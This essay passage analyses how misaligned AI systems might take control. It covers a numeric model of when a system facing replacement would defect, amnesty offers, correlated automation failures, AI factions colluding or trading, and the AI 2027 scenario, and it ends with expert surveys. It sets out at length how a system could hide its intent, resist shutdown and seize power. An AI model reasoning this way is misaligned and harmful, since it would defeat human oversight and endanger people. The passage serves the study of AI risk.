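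| Rise in chance of success per week | Risk of replacement per week | Week in which it acts | Chance of success when it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2% | 49 | 49% |
| 2 points | 2% | 49 | 98% |
| 1 point | 4% | 24 | 24% |
| 2 points | 4% | 24 | 48% |

In this simple model, the risk of replacement alone determines when the system acts, and the rate of progress determines how likely it is to win. If both double, as in the bottom row, the system acts in half the time with almost the same odds as in the top row. In all four rows, developers have a little over a 60 per cent chance of replacing the system before it acts. But its replacement may start with better odds, because people will have given AI more to run by then. Eventually a new system might start with odds so good that it has no reason to wait.

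The table also shows how a smooth rise in capability can lead to a sudden change in behaviour. In the top row, the system's chance of success rises by one point a week for 48 weeks. Its behaviour doesn't change during that time, so anyone who judged it by its record would have trusted it more every week. It then tries to take over in the 49th week.

Replacement matters less to a system if its successor will have the same goals. In the case where the chance of replacement is 60 per cent, the system acts at once. But if there is an even chance that its replacement shares its goals and will have the same 60 per cent chance of success, the value of waiting rises by 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 18 points, to 42 per cent, and the system waits. Convergence on the same final goals would therefore make AI systems more patient. Systems with very different goals have more reason to rush, and rushed attempts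 are more likely to fail and to warn people.

Agent-4 solves this problem by building a successor, Agent-5, whose single goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-4 tries to survive as a group, but its individual copies don't mind being switched off, since that happens constantly in their work. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, by contrast, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of a takeover at only 10 per cent. They could gather more resources by waiting, but a rival American system, Elara-3, would soon overtake them, so they decide to force a confrontation.

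### What is cooperation worth?

A system that cooperates may get some of what it wants. If a year of honest work brings it a tenth as much as a successful takeover would, and the chance of replacement is 60 per cent, waiting is worth 24 + 10 = 34. Acting now has an expected value of 30, so a fairly small benefit is enough to keep the system cooperative for another year.

Developers could raise this benefit on purpose. In "Tales of Takeover in CCF-World", Scott Alexander describes a "model amnesty", in which any system that admits to being misaligned gets plenty of what it wants. (CCF is the compute-centric framework, the model behind Davidson's takeoff forecast.) A system that likes paperclips might get a million of them, and one that wants to have fun might get its own data centre with free electricity. In return, researchers could interview the system, find out where its training went wrong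 and recall other copies of the same model.

If such an offer is worth 40 per cent of a takeover, a system with a 30 per cent chance of success should accept it and a system with a 60 per cent chance should refuse. The amnesty therefore works best early, and Alexander accepts that it would never work on a system that could take over the world alone. The system also has to believe the promise. If it thinks there is an even chance that people will break their word, the offer is worth only 20 per cent, and even the weaker system should refuse. Daniel Kokotajlo, who advised Alexander and later led the work on AI 2027, worried more about people breaking their word than about whether the AI systems would cooperate. AI systems have no legal rights, and a frightened public might not tolerate a misaligned system running in a data centre.

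Some misaligned systems would not be ambitious enough to pursue a long-term plan. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano suggested that some might settle for the equivalent of an island in the Caribbean, and others might cheat on a performance review as soon as they saw how. Their behavior would show people that something was wrong well before a takeover. But he also expected people to patch each failure without fixing its cause, as they do in his 2021 story, so the remaining failures would take longer to appear than any people had seen before.

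### Correlated automation failure

The second part of Christiano's 2019 post contains the best-known account of a sudden loss of control without a sudden jump in capability. At first, influence-seeking systems gain influence by doing useful work and looking harmless. Now and then one fails badly. An automated company might steal its investors' money, or a law-enforcement system might start seizing resources when someone tries to shut it down. People deal with these failures one at a time while they come to depend on more and more automated systems.

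Eventually society could no longer recover from many of these systems failing together, which Christiano called a correlated automation failure. From then on, an influence-seeking system may gain more by preparing for the aftermath of a catastrophe than by continuing to please people. He expected such a failure to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is when recovery would first become impossible. A few systems would go wrong, the disruption would put others in situations unlike any in their training, and frightened people would make things worse.

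He also described a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and find that nobody carries it out. They panic and try to respond, but the response has to go through the same machines.

Correlation matters because it can make many systems fail at once. If a thousand unrelated systems each have a 1 per cent chance of turning on people on a given day, about ten will do so, and it's practically impossible that all thousand will. If they are all copies of one model in the same situation, there may be a 1 per cent chance that all thousand do so and a 99 per cent chance that none do. The average is ten a day in both cases, but police and engineers can cope with ten every day much more easily than with a thousand on one day.

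Systems that aren't copies can also fail together if each one watches the others. Suppose the first of ten systems will defect in any crisis, the second will defect if it sees one other defect, the third if it sees two, and so on. A power cut sets off the first, and soon all ten have defected. But if the second system instead waits for two others to defect, the first defects alone and people switch it off. The two groups would have looked almost identical the day before, so even careful observers might not know whether a crisis would lead one system to defect or all ten.

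Ngo objected that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have a reason to police one another and make society more robust. He pointed out that humanity might already be unable to recover if every world leader launched a coup at the same time. That doesn't make such coups likely, because the leaders would need strong ways to coordinate and to hold one another to their agreements afterwards.

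Wei Dai replied that a catastrophe might still be a faster or surer way to gain influence. A system might expect humans to unite one day and take back what they had lost. It might also expect to grab human property in the confusion, or to receive more power from people desperate for help. He also didn't think this would need much coordination. In China's warlord era, many military commanders became warlords at about the same time without strong agreement among themselves. He thought most leaders don't launch coups today mainly because they don't see what they would gain.

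Ngo answered that the systems that stood to gain would have to work together while others opposed them. He thought this would be difficult if each was about as powerful as a company is now, and fairly easy if each was about as powerful as a country. He expected AI systems to cross that threshold eventually if nobody solved alignment, but he was quite unsure. Wei Dai added that the systems might never cause a catastrophe because they expected to end up with nearly everything anyway, which would be almost as bad for humanity. In that case, humans would be disempowered without any sudden event.

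Ngo's objection is convincing if the systems expect to keep their influence, but weak if they expect to lose it. People could create that second expectation by accident. For example, if a government announced a general shutdown of older AI systems for 1 January, all of them would have the same reason to act in December. This fits Christiano's remark to Ngo that the slow decline might end abruptly when people try to replace the systems. He told Filan that if people didn't push back much, they would instead be like a very rich man whose subordinates accept his instructions, but then nothing happens. How suddenly people lose control may therefore depend as much on when they resist as on the systems' goals.

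A reader who later reread Christiano's post found this part too vague and became less confident in it. The post doesn't explain whether AI systems would need to control armies or power grids before a failure became irreversible, or how well they would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one by one. These are fair complaints. A system that needs human electricians to keep its data centre running has a strong reason to wait, however much confusion there is outside.

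### Would AI systems collude, fight or trade?

Because their means converge, AI systems with different goals have a reason to want the same computers and factories. They might fight over these, but a war would destroy some of them. Suppose two equally strong systems could either split everything evenly or fight a war that destroys a fifth of it. Each would get 50 per cent by sharing, but could expect only 40 per cent by fighting, which is half of what would be left. Both would prefer a deal, as long as each can trust the other to keep it.

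AI 2027 describes one way to provide that trust. Agent-5 and its misaligned Chinese counterpart persuade their governments to replace both of them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The governments think it will serve both countries, but it serves a compromise between the two systems' goals. Both countries make the replacement in stages. If one breaks the deal when the replacement is 30 per cent complete, it has to fight both its rival and the 30 per cent of its own machines that already run Consensus-1.

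This assumes that the AI systems can build a successor that reliably keeps an agreement, which is the alignment problem that humans haven't solved. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the systems are fairly sure, but not certain, that they have succeeded. They also need chips that can run only the new system, and making those chips takes nearly a year. So a deal between AI systems may take a long time to complete even if they think very fast, and it could collapse in the meantime.

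AI systems can collude without making a deal. Christiano gave Filan the example of systems that each want good performance figures sent back to the data centres where developers train them. Without sharing goals or negotiating, they could each see that they'd all benefit if people lost control of those figures. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents cooperated with little bargaining, but nearly all of them ran on the same model, so the incident is weak evidence about systems from rival companies.

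Alexander expected the sides in such negotiations to divide by company. If three to ten companies can train the largest models, and a system's deepest values come from that training, then all copies of one company's model form a natural faction, which he compared to a hive. The factions could make treaties as countries do, while humans, with billions of competing agendas, would be at a disadvantage. Training each copy differently might create smaller factions and leave humans more room to bargain, but Kokotajlo wasn't enthusiastic about this as a safety plan because too many things could go wrong.

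Humans could also join a coalition. If two AI factions each hold 45 per cent of the power and people hold 10 per cent, either faction can win with human help, so both have a reason to offer people good terms. A faction with 60 per cent wouldn't need that help. Alexander gives the example of Native Americans, who were valuable allies to the French against the British but lost much of their bargaining power when Europeans stopped needing their help. Kokotajlo gave only about a 5 per cent chance that misaligned AI systems would find it useful to keep markets and laws, with some rights for humans under them.

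An aligned system as powerful as its rivals would help much more, though it might be easy to threaten. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, Elara-3 represents the United States and its allies and would probably win a war. But unlike its opponents, it cares about the people who would die, so it agrees to give its opponents three-quarters of space in return for peace. They had estimated their chance of a takeover at only 10 per cent, so this would have been a terrible deal if Elara-3 had cared only about its expected share. In the happier ending of AI 2027, the aligned American system is clearly stronger and gives up much less. Its Chinese rival accepts some resources in the depths of space.

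### Four combinations

In 2021 Clarke and his co-author Sammy Martin classified seven takeover scenarios by whether AI capabilities jump, whether one system or many take over, and which misaligned goals the systems have. How suddenly people lose control isn't one of these variables, and it doesn't follow from them. Crossing it with the speed of takeoff gives four combinations:

| | Gradual loss of control | Sudden loss of control |
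|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | People hand more and more decisions to systems that pursue proxies | Influence-seeking systems behave well for years, then defect together in a crisis |
| Fast takeoff | A laboratory builds superhuman AI within a year, and governments and firms then hand over their decisions piecemeal | One system becomes superintelligent within months and seizes power before anyone can stop it |

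The top left is the scenario in the first part of Christiano's 2019 post, and the top right is his correlated automation failure. Kokotajlo has described another route to the top right, in which progress is fast by today's standards but without sudden jumps. Many AI systems share the economy until one buys more computers, improves itself faster than the others and gets far enough ahead to defeat them all.

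The bottom right is the scenario most readers remember from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The flash economy is a version with several systems, although people in that story get free food and housing for about a year before they find out they can no longer object.

Alexander's main story belongs in the bottom left, or near it. Progress is continuous, and the power of AI relative to humans rises until humans no longer matter. He compares this to how leaders invited Europeans into their civil wars. When one side offered the British a foothold in return for military aid, the other had to make a deal with the French, and after enough of these deals the country belonged to Europeans. Everyone could see it coming but couldn't work together to stop it. The story doesn't require a moment when the AI systems go rogue. But Alexander expects all of this to happen within the three or four years of Davidson's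 takeoff forecast, so it would be gradual only compared with a coup.

Across Clarke and Martin's slow scenarios, the point of no return comes earlier the further the systems' goals are from what people want. Systems that try to make the world look good to people must be very sophisticated to take control while still making it look good. Influence-seeking systems with unrelated goals only need to stop people from taking control back, which they could do sooner. If they happened to have similar goals or cooperated well, they could pool their resources and do it sooner still. So if AI systems do converge on power-seeking, humans probably lose control at a lower level of AI capability, whether or not they lose it quickly.

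Slow scenarios also require people to repeat the same mistake for years. In a fast scenario with a single system, one bad decision to build or release it may be enough, but in a slow one, companies and governments have to keep deploying AI despite any accidents and objections from critics. They might do so because competition is strong or because there are few accidents. If dangerous systems understand that an early accident would get them shut down, they have a reason to avoid causing one. Their patience could make a slow scenario more plausible and the eventual disempowerment more sudden.

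### Where does AI 2027 fit?

AI 2027 is hard to place among these combinations because its humans lose control long before they notice. By August 2027, OpenBrain has AI that beats the best human researchers at every part of AI research, and by December it has superintelligence. In September, researchers find signs that Agent-4 is deceiving them. The evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind, so in October a committee of company leaders and officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5, which OpenBrain deploys in November.

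By December, Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup, but people might still shut it down. So it instead gives politicians excellent advice, wins more independence, and breaks the rules only when it is extremely sure that nobody will catch it. December is probably the last month when humans have any chance of controlling their future. In 2028 the economy booms and Agent-5 moves into the armed forces. The fake treaty follows in 2029. In mid-2030, when people have become an obstacle to its factories, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

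If we measure disempowerment by when people can no longer reverse it, it takes about three months in this story and results from deliberate action, so it counts as an abrupt takeover. To the people living through them, the same events look like two and a half years of growing wealth and trust.

The timing argument explains why Consensus-1 waits so long. By 2029 it has no rival and faces almost no risk of replacement, so it loses little by waiting while its chance of success is still rising. A power-seeking system is likely to strike suddenly when it faces a threat and to take its time when it doesn't. Power-seeking therefore gives less reason to expect a dramatic takeover, but a calm period is also poor evidence that the system is safe.

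The story is speculative. Its authors compare predicting the strategy of systems smarter than people to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and they say they aren't particularly attached to this version, having explored many others. But the story doesn't need Agent-5 to talk anybody into anything extraordinary, which is a common weakness in such stories. They say it would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. The story depends much more on the committee's vote. In the scenario's happier ending, which starts from the same meeting, the committee decides to slow down.

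### What have researchers expected?

Few surveys have asked experts how a takeover would happen. Two surveys, from 2012–14 and 2016–17, asked how likely a catastrophe was, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier (who posts as apc) and Schuett asked instead which kind of catastrophe was most likely, assuming AI had caused one. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied.

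On average, respondents assigned 16 per cent of the probability to a single system quickly taking over the world, 16 per cent to influence-seeking systems failing together, and 18 per cent to a loss of control through easily measured goals. The rest went to war, misuse and other scenarios. The first two scenarios, the more sudden ones, therefore received about two-thirds of the probability assigned to AI takeover, and the classic single-system scenario accounted for only half of that.

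Respondents varied widely around these averages. For each scenario, at least one respondent gave it 70 per cent or more, while nearly two-thirds of respondents gave 10 per cent or less to at least three of the scenarios. Their median self-rated confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The scenarios also overlap, as Clarke and colleagues acknowledge. A world could drift for years, as the first part of Christiano's post describes, and then end in a correlated failure, and respondents may have counted that world under different scenarios.

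About 69 per cent of respondents had become less convinced of the single-system scenario since entering the field. That may only mean they now expected something else to happen first. The survey is more than six years old, so the specialists answered before anyone had seen AI agents organise an attack on a real company.

Surveys of a wider group are less useful here. In a large AI Impacts survey, the median machine-learning researcher gave roughly a 5 to 10 per cent chance of human extinction from human-level AI. That figure covers extinction by any route, so someone who expects a coup and someone who expects a long decline could give the same answer.
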